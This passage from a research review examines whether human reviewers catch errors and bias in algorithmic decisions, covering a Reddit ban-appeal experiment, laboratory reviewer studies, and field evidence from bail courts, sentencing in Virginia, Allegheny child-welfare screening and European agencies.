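| Appeals that a moderator answered | 263 (60%) | 105 (24%) |
| Bans lifted | 48 (11.0%) | 42 (9.5%) |

The form worked well for the moderators. They had 70% fewer appeals to read, and the number of toxic ones they saw fell from 58 to 5. They replied to 80% of the appeals that reached them, up from 60%, and later asked to use the system for every ban appeal. But among everyone who tried to appeal, the chance of getting any answer from a human fell from 60% to 24%.

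Those who finished the form took a median of less than five minutes, but 70% of users gave up. Atreja and colleagues conclude that the people who gave up were toxic or insincere. Users whose first message was toxic according to an automated classifier did give up more often (52 of 57, compared with 259 of the other 385). But about 83% of those who gave up had written a first message that the classifier did not consider toxic, and nobody measured their sincerity.

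There is some evidence that people with better cases were likelier to persist. The researchers trained a model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict from the first message whether an appeal would succeed. Let s be this predicted chance of success and p the probability that the person finishes the form. The fitted relationship is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.051 + 3.408s.

p is about 33% for someone with a 10% chance of success and about 66% for someone with a 50% chance. The form therefore discouraged weak appeals more than strong ones, but if the equation still holds at 50%, about a third of the people with that chance would have given up.

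It is also uncertain whether the form reduced the number of people who won. The difference between 48 and 42 is not statistically significant, but with so few successes, that is only weak evidence that the form did no harm. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change in the success rate runs from a gain of 2.5 percentage points to a loss of 5.5. Since only 11% won under the ordinary process, the data are compatible with the form having no effect, but also with it preventing half of the people who would have won from winning.

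Slightly fewer people got their bans lifted with the form than under the ordinary process, yet the share of reviewed bans that moderators lifted rose from 11% to 32%. The rate rose because most of the people who would have lost, and perhaps some who would have won, never reached a moderator. A transparency report that gave only the overturn rate could therefore have made appeals look almost three times as successful.

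The form is also poorly suited to contesting a moderator's mistake. Moderators said they were more likely to lift a ban if the user apologised or explained the circumstances, and less likely if the user would not admit any fault. That makes sense when someone broke a rule and wants a second chance. But one moderator admitted that they sometimes ban people because they "simply did not get the joke". A user banned for that reason still has to fill in a form that asks which rule they broke, and may have a better chance of getting the ban lifted by apologising than by explaining the joke.

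Some people had also missed information they needed to appeal. In a three-week pilot, 11 of the 34 users who completed the form wrote that they did not know why the moderators had banned them, although their ban message gave the reason. The researchers responded by making users copy out the reason.

Spending five minutes on a form is harder for some people than for others. The form was in English, and Atreja and colleagues acknowledge that people with another first language may have found it harder, but they collected no demographic data, so they could not check. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* reports interviews with people who had lost their accounts. Transgender users and sex workers in particular described serious barriers to getting them back. These interviews give reason to doubt that only insincere people give up, though they don't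 measure how often appeals fail.

The results from r/pics may not carry over to a bank or a welfare office. Someone refused a benefit may have no money for food, which should make them more willing to finish a form than a banned user, who can still look at the pictures. But a welfare form is likely to take much longer than five minutes, and the illness or lack of documents that makes it hard to finish may also be why the claimant needs the benefit.

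### Why an appeal seems to help in one study and not in another

The simplest explanation for the conflict between the Kim experiment and the 2020 study is that they measured people's views at different stages of an appeal. Kim's respondents read that an appeal was available but never learned its outcome, while the social media users wrote appeals that could not help them. People may value the prospect of an appeal but lose interest once it has failed. The Facebook study supports this, since agreement with the outcome affected legitimacy much more than the choice of judge did.

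The two studies also conflict less than they appear to, because neither found an appeal that made people feel in control. Kim's respondents rated the process as fairer with an appeal, but still leaned towards saying that Kim had no influence over the outcome.

The kind of dispute probably matters as well. A loan refusal often depends on facts about the applicant, and Kim could send the bank new information. People who appeal the removal of a post often object to the rule, or to a machine applying it, and a second reading under the same rule doesn't help them. So an appeal should do more for agency when the dispute is about facts, unless the reviewer also has the authority to change rules.

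An experiment could separate these explanations by granting a random half of the appeals and asking people for ratings before and after they hear the result. If those who lost still gave higher ratings than people who had no appeal, that would be good evidence that a hearing has value in itself. If only the winners did, the appeal would matter mainly for its result. In the r/pics experiment, 90 of 880 appeals succeeded, but the researchers did not ask users what they thought of the process.

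## Experiments on reviewers: can people catch an algorithm's mistakes?

The moderators of r/pics and the employee who checks files at Kim's bank can help someone only if they recognise a wrong decision. To find out how often people do, researchers give them advice from an algorithm, make sure some of it is wrong, and compare their decisions with the right answers. The participants in these experiments are the reviewers, while the decision subject is usually just a profile on a screen and can't contact them.

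### What a useful override takes

A reviewer at the bank has to notice that the decision to refuse Kim might be wrong, then have a reason to change it, such as a receipt showing that Kim paid a debt the file still lists. The reviewer also has to leave most other decisions alone, because changing them on a hunch will harm some applicants while helping others.

That last requirement is stricter than it sounds. Let e be the share of the algorithm's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review improves accuracy only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, which means that

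c / f > (1 − e) / e.

If the algorithm is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one to correct more errors than they introduce. If it is wrong 2% of the time, they must be more than 49 times as likely.

*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, imagines a hospital whose AI tool diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and whose doctors diagnose 80% correctly. If each diagnosis is a yes or no, and the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, doctor and tool will disagree about 26 of every 100 patients. The tool will be right in 18 of those cases and the doctor in 8, and the doctor has to work out which 8 cases those are.

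### Many changes, little improvement

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, just over half of them students at one technical university, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as their favourite subject and their family's socio-economic status. They could take advice from a statistical model or another person, and knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The advice automatically became the answer for 108 participants, while the other 184 could change it.

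People chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its advice unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. When they could adjust it, they were also more confident in their answers (48 out of 100, compared with 41), but their answers were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4.

These reviewers changed the algorithm's advice 63% of the time, so they weren't approving everything they saw. But they were slightly less likely to adjust the recommendations with the largest errors (60%) than the others (64%), and when they did adjust those recommendations, they made smaller changes.

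The experiment is a good test of reviewers who see only what the algorithm saw, as many do, but it is weaker evidence about whether people can catch a visible mistake. When a student with an ordinary profile scores in the top 5%, the prediction error is large, but nothing in the profile could have warned anybody. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, such a prediction may be epistemically correct and still turn out normatively wrong.

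### Meeting a wrong answer halfway

Two other experiments used mistakes that reviewers could see. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 Spanish participants judge three criminal cases. Each case came with seven witness testimonies that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case its rating contradicted the testimonies. Some participants gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's assessment, and the others afterwards. All participants also had to confirm or change the AI's assessment.

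| In the case where the AI was wrong | Judged before seeing the AI (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment was correct | 66% | 37% |
| Changed the AI's assessment to the correct one | 43% | 34% |
| Changed it to "medium" | 43% | 46% |
| Kept the wrong assessment | 14% | 20% |

Judging cases before seeing the AI's assessment made people much more accurate, but most of that advantage disappeared once they saw it. The remaining gap, 43% to 34%, is not statistically significant. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had the same result. When they confirmed or changed the AI's assessments, 31% of those who had judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 30% of the others.

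In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 participants kept the AI's wrong assessment, while 67 settled on a medium probability of guilt, halfway between the witnesses' accounts and the AI's assessment. An override rate would count those 67 judgments as departures from the algorithm, though a defendant whom every witness had cleared would hardly see them as corrections.

Other research gives more support to having reviewers judge a case before they see the algorithm's answer. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which participants estimated the chance that defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made their own estimate, then saw the algorithm's and could revise. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people tried to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish, and those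 who answered before seeing wrong AI advice did better than those who saw it first. An independent first judgment probably helps reviewers notice an error. It is less clear that they will keep to that judgment once they see the AI's answer, so Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should settle disagreements between the human and the AI.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 Greek teachers on an even easier task. Each teacher saw a piece of student work, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The work deserved either 8 or 2, so the proposed mark was three points too harsh or too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to a colleague or to an AI grader, then asked the teachers for their own mark.

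When the proposed mark was too harsh, the teachers' marks were off by 1.39 points on average when the proposal was labelled as a colleague's and by 1.59 when it was labelled as an AI's. In these raw averages, the error is about 14% larger with the AI label. The study's headline figure of 22% comes from a regression that estimates the difference at 0.30 points. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

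So the AI label made teachers worse at correcting errors that hurt a student, and had no clear effect on how well they corrected errors that helped one. The larger problem was that teachers corrected too little even without the AI label. With a colleague's mark and the list of correct answers in front of them, they still left nearly half of the original three-point error uncorrected. They were probably doing much the same as the participants who chose "medium", moving towards the right answer but stopping early.

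The teachers' distrust of AI did not protect the students either. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the teachers rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, yet deferred to it more when it was harsh. This pattern was strongest among younger, more educated and more tech-confident teachers, so an employer can't assume that hiring such people will prevent it.

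The researchers checked that the errors resembled those ChatGPT-4o made when grading the same kind of work, which makes this one of the few reviewer experiments to use errors like a language model's. ChatGPT-4o is now old, and its successors make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. In-Mind reports that people find it harder to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones as systems become more advanced.

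### Whose bias gets through

Lawmakers also expect reviewers to stop discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a large experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They did sums for five minutes, which stood in for work, and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The researchers used the results to train models that recommended whom to hire or lend to. One version used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version did not use gender or nationality.

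Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants, earning more if the people they picked did well. About a third had the fair AI, a third the discriminatory one and a third none. The researchers told them which AI they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't help, because the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. The fair AI did not reduce the preference for Germans.

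The professionals relied on the AI very little. When it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, hardly more often than chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following it. Yet the algorithm's bias still tilted the results against women. A bank's reviewers could therefore depart from its algorithm in nearly half of all cases, which might look like vigorous oversight, and still let its bias affect the results.

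The professionals' own preferences mattered too, about as much with either AI as with none. Earlier research cited by Gaudeul and colleagues found that people can be more selective, following advice when it suits what they already believe. In one such study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) showed participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. People followed the prediction no more readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But whatever the source, they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern called selective adherence. The pattern did not appear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with civil servants, shortly after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm.

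Green and Chen found something similar in another 2019 experiment, on predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Agudo and colleagues report that participants agreed with the algorithm more when it rated Black defendants as high risk or white defendants as low risk. If reviewers mainly correct errors that surprise them, people who already face negative stereotypes will get the fewest corrections.

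The evidence for automation bias is mixed. Agudo and colleagues cite a study of drug prescribing in which wrong computer advice raised errors by 56.9%. But when experiments compare a machine's advice with identical human advice, the difference is often small or absent. Sele and Chugunova's participants were equally likely to change either kind, and when they did, they moved the human advice only about 0.9 percentiles further. People seem to have trouble rejecting any answer they are given at the start. Replacing the algorithm's recommendation with a junior colleague's would therefore not help Kim much.

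### Explanations, feedback and time

A 2022 online experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter, summarised in Walter's *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023), tested whether explaining an algorithm helps people judge its advice and make better decisions. Participants received advice from a biased algorithm. When they also got a simple explanation of how it worked, more of them identified the bias. But people can recognise bad advice without knowing the right answer, and the participants' decisions did not improve on average.

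Feedback on past decisions worked better, improving both the decisions and people's ability to spot the bias. Walter gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear. In an article for The Parliament Magazine, Walter also reports that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even with an explanation and several rounds of practice. The two findings are consistent if practice teaches people little without feedback.

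But a bank can give its reviewers only part of this feedback, because it finds out when an approved borrower defaults but never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Reviewers who learn only from defaults will become warier of approving people without getting better at spotting wrongful refusals. Successful appeals could supply some of the missing feedback if the bank tells the original reviewer about them.

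A simple warning may help people notice an AI's mistakes. In an experiment with 198 people, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that 93% of those told that the AI could err later reported noticing mistakes, compared with 81.6% of the rest. The gain is modest, and it covers only noticing mistakes, as reported by the participants themselves. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study were warned specifically about discrimination, yet they followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one.

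Working conditions also affect how well reviewers catch mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely too much on automated advice, and that having to answer to others for a decision reduces this automation bias. An employee who reviews 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. Participants in most of these experiments had no such workload, so the results may overstate how well real reviewers perform.

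Reviewers also need to be willing to overrule the algorithm. In follow-up interviews, 13 professionals from the Joint Research Centre's study said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A reviewer may have full formal authority and still think that using it is disloyal. In-Mind warns that if a doctor has no power to change an AI's diagnosis, patients may trust the diagnosis more simply because a doctor is there.

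### When the algorithm is usually right

Suppose a bank's algorithm decides 900 of 1,000 applications correctly and 100 wrongly. In 20 of the wrong decisions, the applicant has a document that proves the mistake, as Kim does. A reviewer who can change any decision corrects those 20 and 10 others, but wrongly reverses 45 of the 900 correct ones. The bank ends up with 115 errors instead of 100, even though Kim rightly gets the loan.

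The bank's decisions would be more accurate overall without the reviewer. But then nobody would read the 20 documents, and a system's average accuracy doesn't justify leaving a decision in place when the applicant can prove it is wrong. It would be better to let the reviewer override the algorithm only when an applicant supplies a relevant fact that the model lacked. The reviewer could then correct those 20 decisions while introducing very few errors into the rest.

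Most facts are less conclusive than a receipt. Imagine that the algorithm refuses loans to 100 people who fell behind on their payments, and all of them write to say they were ill. The reviewer believes them and approves the loans. Later, 45 repay and 55 do not. By the usual measure, the reviewer has added ten errors. The reviewer has also given loans to 45 people who could repay but whom the algorithm had refused, because its data included the missed payments but not the illness.

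Whether that is worth ten errors depends on how much harm the 55 bad loans do, and to whom. A bank can absorb some losses, but a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than if the bank had refused the loan. In a bail decision, a mistaken release may harm a stranger. Accuracy can't settle the question because it gives every error the same weight. The case for listening to the applicant seems strong for a loan of moderate size, and it gets weaker as the harm to others grows.

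*Better together* makes the general argument for this kind of discretion. It finds three claims in the literature about how oversight serves fairness, including that humans can bring empathy and sensitivity to context. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study agreed, and thought they were most useful for assessing an individual's specific situation. Yet the same professionals favoured applicants from their own country. Discretion that lets a reviewer approve someone because of a moving letter also lets them refuse someone because of a bad impression.

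A bank could allow reviewers to use such impressions only in the applicant's favour. That wouldn't work for hiring, because favouring one applicant hurts the others competing for the same job. It is safer for employers to insist on facts they can check.

### Testing oversight before relying on it

Since review works in some settings and not in others, Walter proposes that the EU require developers to test, for each high-risk system, whether people can judge the quality of the algorithm's advice and overrule it when necessary. The simplest test compares outcomes under human oversight with what would have happened had nobody intervened. In The Parliament Magazine, Walter asks for randomised controlled trials as part of the assessment that high-risk systems already must undergo. Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted, requires no such trial.

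Walter is less consistent about what should follow a failed test. The policy brief says nobody should then rely on human oversight and the law should limit or prohibit it. The magazine article says a system should not be used in its current form if oversight cannot prevent its biases. The article's position protects decision subjects better. Removing an ineffective reviewer might improve accuracy a little, but people would still be subject to the same biased algorithm and would have one fewer person to talk to about their case.

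Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect regulators to choose something between a checklist and a full experiment. A checklist might cover whether the reviewer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. It is cheap, but an organisation could tick every box without its reviewers ever catching a mistake. Experiments measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, but they require expert staff and the results may not carry over to another office. How often to repeat them is also unclear, since a software update or a change of staff could make the old result worthless. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt.

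Kim's bank could run a simple experiment by slipping 200 prepared files into its reviewers' normal work, half with a wrong recommendation and half with a right one. If the reviewers changed 30 of the wrong recommendations and 5 of the right ones, they would be six times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a right one. When an algorithm errs 10% of the time, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to do so to improve accuracy, so this review would make decisions less accurate. Reviewers should not know which files are prepared, and the bank should spread them over several weeks, because a sudden run of errors would make reviewers suspicious.

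Fairness is harder to test this way. Langer and colleagues point out that no system can satisfy all the definitions of fairness at once. The bank would therefore have to decide what counts as a wrong recommendation before preparing the files.

The choice of files also determines what the bank learns about how it treats applicants. If every prepared file contains just the data the model used, the test measures only how well reviewers second-guess the model. Some files should therefore include a letter from the applicant with a fact the model never had, such as proof that a debt is paid. Others should include a letter that sounds just as sincere but gives no good reason to change the decision.

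## Field studies: what human reviewers do in courts and public agencies

Judges and caseworkers who use algorithms at work have more experience than the participants in reviewer experiments, and they often know things the algorithm doesn't. But they also have heavy workloads and may be blamed if a decision goes badly. Their decisions are harder to study because researchers don't have the right answers to compare them with. If a judge keeps a man in jail before his trial, no one can find out whether he would have committed a crime if released.

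### A score in half of the bail hearings

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer holds a short hearing soon after an arrest. The officer, whom most of the research calls the judge, can release the person on a signature bond (a written promise to return to court) or require cash bail. The county wanted to know whether an algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, would improve these decisions. The assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

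In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases as they arrived from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The judge received the scores and recommendation only if the number was even. Nobody could choose a number, so the two groups of arrestees differed only by chance.

The percentages below come from case counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which cover 1,891 early cases.

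| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash although the algorithm recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Judge gave a signature bond although the algorithm recommended cash | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Judge required cash, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

When the judge saw the recommendation, they disagreed with it in about a quarter of cases. Without seeing it, they would have disagreed in 30%, so the recommendation changed only about 6 decisions in 100. It also left total cash bail unchanged, because some people got a harsher decision and others a milder one.

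To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers needed to know how many people had to post cash bail needlessly, which nobody can observe directly. Let r be the share of arrestees who would behave well on a signature bond, and t the share who got one and behaved well. The share who needlessly faced cash bail is then r − t. Nobody knows r, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups apart from chance, so it cancels out when the groups are compared. If t is 58% in one group and 60% in the other, the share who needlessly faced cash bail is 2 percentage points lower in the second group, whatever r is.

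By this method, the recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy and did not help the judge choose which ones to override. Yet the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, because it would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on many more people, especially non-white arrestees. Most of the judge's overrides were lenient, and they protected people from the algorithm's harsh recommendations.

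How well the judge did depends on how bad needless bail is compared with the harm it is meant to prevent. For missed court dates, the judge did better in these data if one needless cash bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. For violent crime, the threshold is only 0.35. Below these thresholds, the results are inconclusive. In September 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues also reported that a large language model, Llama 3, did worse than the judge. Llama 3 is now old and saw only the facts the scoring tool used, so this is weak evidence of what a current model with the whole file could do.

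*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, covers more cases and a longer follow-up. It found that the scores did affect some people considerably. Among arrestees with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the scores were available and 58% when they were not. But the scores did not significantly change new crime (28% with the scores and 27% without), missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. The researchers' best guess is that the scores predicted behaviour poorly and that bail hardly affects behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. The county kept the scores anyway, and the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* says commissioners may use them but need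 not follow them.

Arrestees had some voice, mostly through other people. A defence lawyer sometimes told the judge how long the arrestee had lived in the area and whether they had a job or family there. This information usually came from a paralegal's interview with the arrestee. In the half of hearings with scores, the defence lawyer saw the scores too and could argue against them. Imai and colleagues did not have the information that lawyers gave the judge, so nobody knows how many of the lenient overrides came from something the arrestee had said.

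### Do judges override the right cases?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in a different setting and reached a much less favorable conclusion about them. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation, along with details the algorithm did not use, such as the current charges and the defendant's mental health. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of the recommendations to detain high-risk ones. These rates are close to those of the Dane County judge who saw the scores (11% and 48%).

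Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose no better than at random. Their estimate relies on defendants being assigned to judges largely by chance. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would detain, and how those people behave shows roughly what the strict judges' detainees would have done if released.

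The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic events. The second difference matters because defendants cannot control such events. Albright reports that the same researchers found, for example, that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

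The two studies used different tests of whether judges beat algorithms, which is why their results appear to conflict. In Dane County, the algorithm recommended cash bail for 36% of people while the judge required it for 25%, and the algorithm did badly largely because it was so harsh. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that released the same share of people, so their comparison tests only who gets released. A human reviewer can therefore make a severe system less harsh even if they are poor at telling which individuals deserve an exception. That protects arrestees as a group, but it gives an arrestee with a good case little assurance that the judge will recognise it.

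### Blame and leniency in Kentucky

The best evidence on why judges follow a recommendation comes from Kentucky. Before June 2011, judges there could hear whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. A new law then recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but did not change how the algorithm calculated risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the risk rating.

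Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for defendants at low and moderate risk after the law was introduced, though it should have had little effect if judges cared about the algorithm only as a source of information. Part of the rise came from judges who had not been using the risk levels before and now had to consider them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whom any judge could already see were low risk.

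Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame. Let p be the chance that a defendant misbehaves after release without money bail, and b the damage to the judge's reputation if that happens. Let q be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and d the cost to the judge of having jailed someone. The judge sets money bail when

qd < pb.

Suppose that q is 0.5 and d is 2, so the judge's expected loss from money bail is 1. If p is 0.2 and b is 10, the expected loss from leniency is 2, and the judge sets money bail. Suppose the legislature then recommends leniency, and b falls to 4 because the judge can point to the law if something goes wrong. The expected loss from leniency falls to 0.8, so the judge releases the same defendant.

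Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac much the same thing in interviews. A judge faces larger consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. By the same reasoning, a recommendation to detain should make leniency riskier for the judge. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. The calls came partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. So an algorithm's harsh recommendation could be harder for a decision subject to overcome than a lenient one, even if a reviewer is formally free to reject both.

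Kentucky's judges still often overrode the recommendations. In the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. It rose by 4, from 63% to 67%. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of these defendants, overriding the recommendation for the other 63%. The small rise in releases is compatible with Albright's large effect, because some defendants would have paid money bail and gone home anyway, so a lenient decision saved them money but did not change whether they were released. The effect also faded. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months.

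According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, an earlier study by Albright found that the gap between Black and white defendants widened after the law for two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

Defendants had almost no part in this process. A pretrial officer interviewed them, calculated the score and then telephoned the judge, who usually decided within minutes. To override the recommendation, the judge only had to give the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk". Defendants could give the officer facts, but they were not on the call and so could not respond to the judge's reason.

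### Young defendants in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, to help keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just on either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative to incarceration. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges still gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people recommended for one.

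The judges departed from the algorithm's recommendations most consistently for young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so an algorithm that predicts crime gives young defendants high scores. But judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. After judges began receiving the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

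These overrides were mistakes if judged only by predicted crime, but they may not have been if a sentence should also reflect how much someone is to blame, which the score does not measure. Green describes the underlying dilemma: officials must apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to individual circumstances, and there is no objectively right balance. Stevenson and Doleac found no solid evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use them less over time. The 2024 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* estimates that strictly following the scores would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

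The scores did not detectably widen racial gaps across the state, but the gaps did widen in the courts that relied most on the scores. This was partly because judges used their discretion to show leniency more often to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. A Black defendant who gets the recommended sentence cannot tell from his own case that a white defendant might have been treated more leniently. His lawyer can plead for leniency, but the study does not show how often such pleas led judges to override the recommendation.

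Judges also vary a lot in how they use risk scores. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) cites several studies of courts where staff had mixed opinions of the scores and some used them much more than others. *Man and Machine*, a March 2026 review, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. For a defendant, which judge hears the case can therefore matter more than whether the court uses an algorithm.

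### When the Allegheny tool showed the wrong score

The most encouraging evidence about reviewers comes from a software error in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there decide whether to investigate a family after someone reports possible abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, an algorithm has helped them by rating the risk to the children from 1 to 20. For some time, the system looked up certain records incorrectly and returned zeros, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later calculated the correct scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the workers' decisions up to December 2017 with both the scores they saw and the correct ones.

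The workers often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, because the agency later offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

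Workers also disagreed with the tool when doing so took extra effort. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. Workers investigated only 66% of these cases, and 57% of those labeled by mistake.

These reviewers succeeded where many laboratory participants failed, probably because they had better information. They knew what the caller had said and could open the county records that the algorithm was misreading. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and it showed them only a number, with no explanation that might have persuaded them to stop looking. The researchers wonder whether staff hired later would do as well. The study also tests only one kind of mistake. A worker who can see a parent's real record is well placed to notice that a score is based on a blank one, but may do no better than anyone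 else when the record is correct but the score calculated from it is wrong.

Workers were good at spotting scores that were too low, but they showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high, except in the top range. A score that is too low may leave a child in danger, whereas one that is too high may lead to an investigation of a family that has done nothing wrong. Parents would most want to contest scores that are too high, but they have no chance to do so because the workers decide before a social worker visits the family. The only outsider the workers hear from is the person who made the report.

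*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) studied the same hotline over four years. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20%. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations. The main finding held when the researchers repeated the analysis with updated data from the county.

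In Kentucky, by contrast, overrides widened the racial gap. But Cheng and colleagues compared the workers with an algorithm acting alone, while Albright compared judges before and after a recommendation. The Allegheny result shows that human discretion can offset an algorithm's disparities, but not that Black families were better off with the tool than without it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* did find that the share of Black children investigated fell slightly after the tool arrived.

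### Offices where almost nobody overrides

Some European agencies report far fewer overrides than any American court. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that employment advisers changed the algorithm's category for a job seeker in fewer than one in 100 cases. Job seekers answered the adviser's questions but could not appeal the category. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its constitutional court objected to the legal basis for the profiling.

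Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, based largely on the woman's account, and the resulting risk level determines how much protection she gets. The officer may raise that level. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers left it unchanged in about 95% of cases. That figure predates VioGén 2, a revised version that Spain introduced in January 2025.

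RisCanvi estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, and staff consider its rating when they decide on leave and parole. According to a 2021 investigation in the newspaper *La Vanguardia*, staff disagreed with the rating in about 3% of cases. The prisons were still using RisCanvi when Eticas published an audit of it in 2024.

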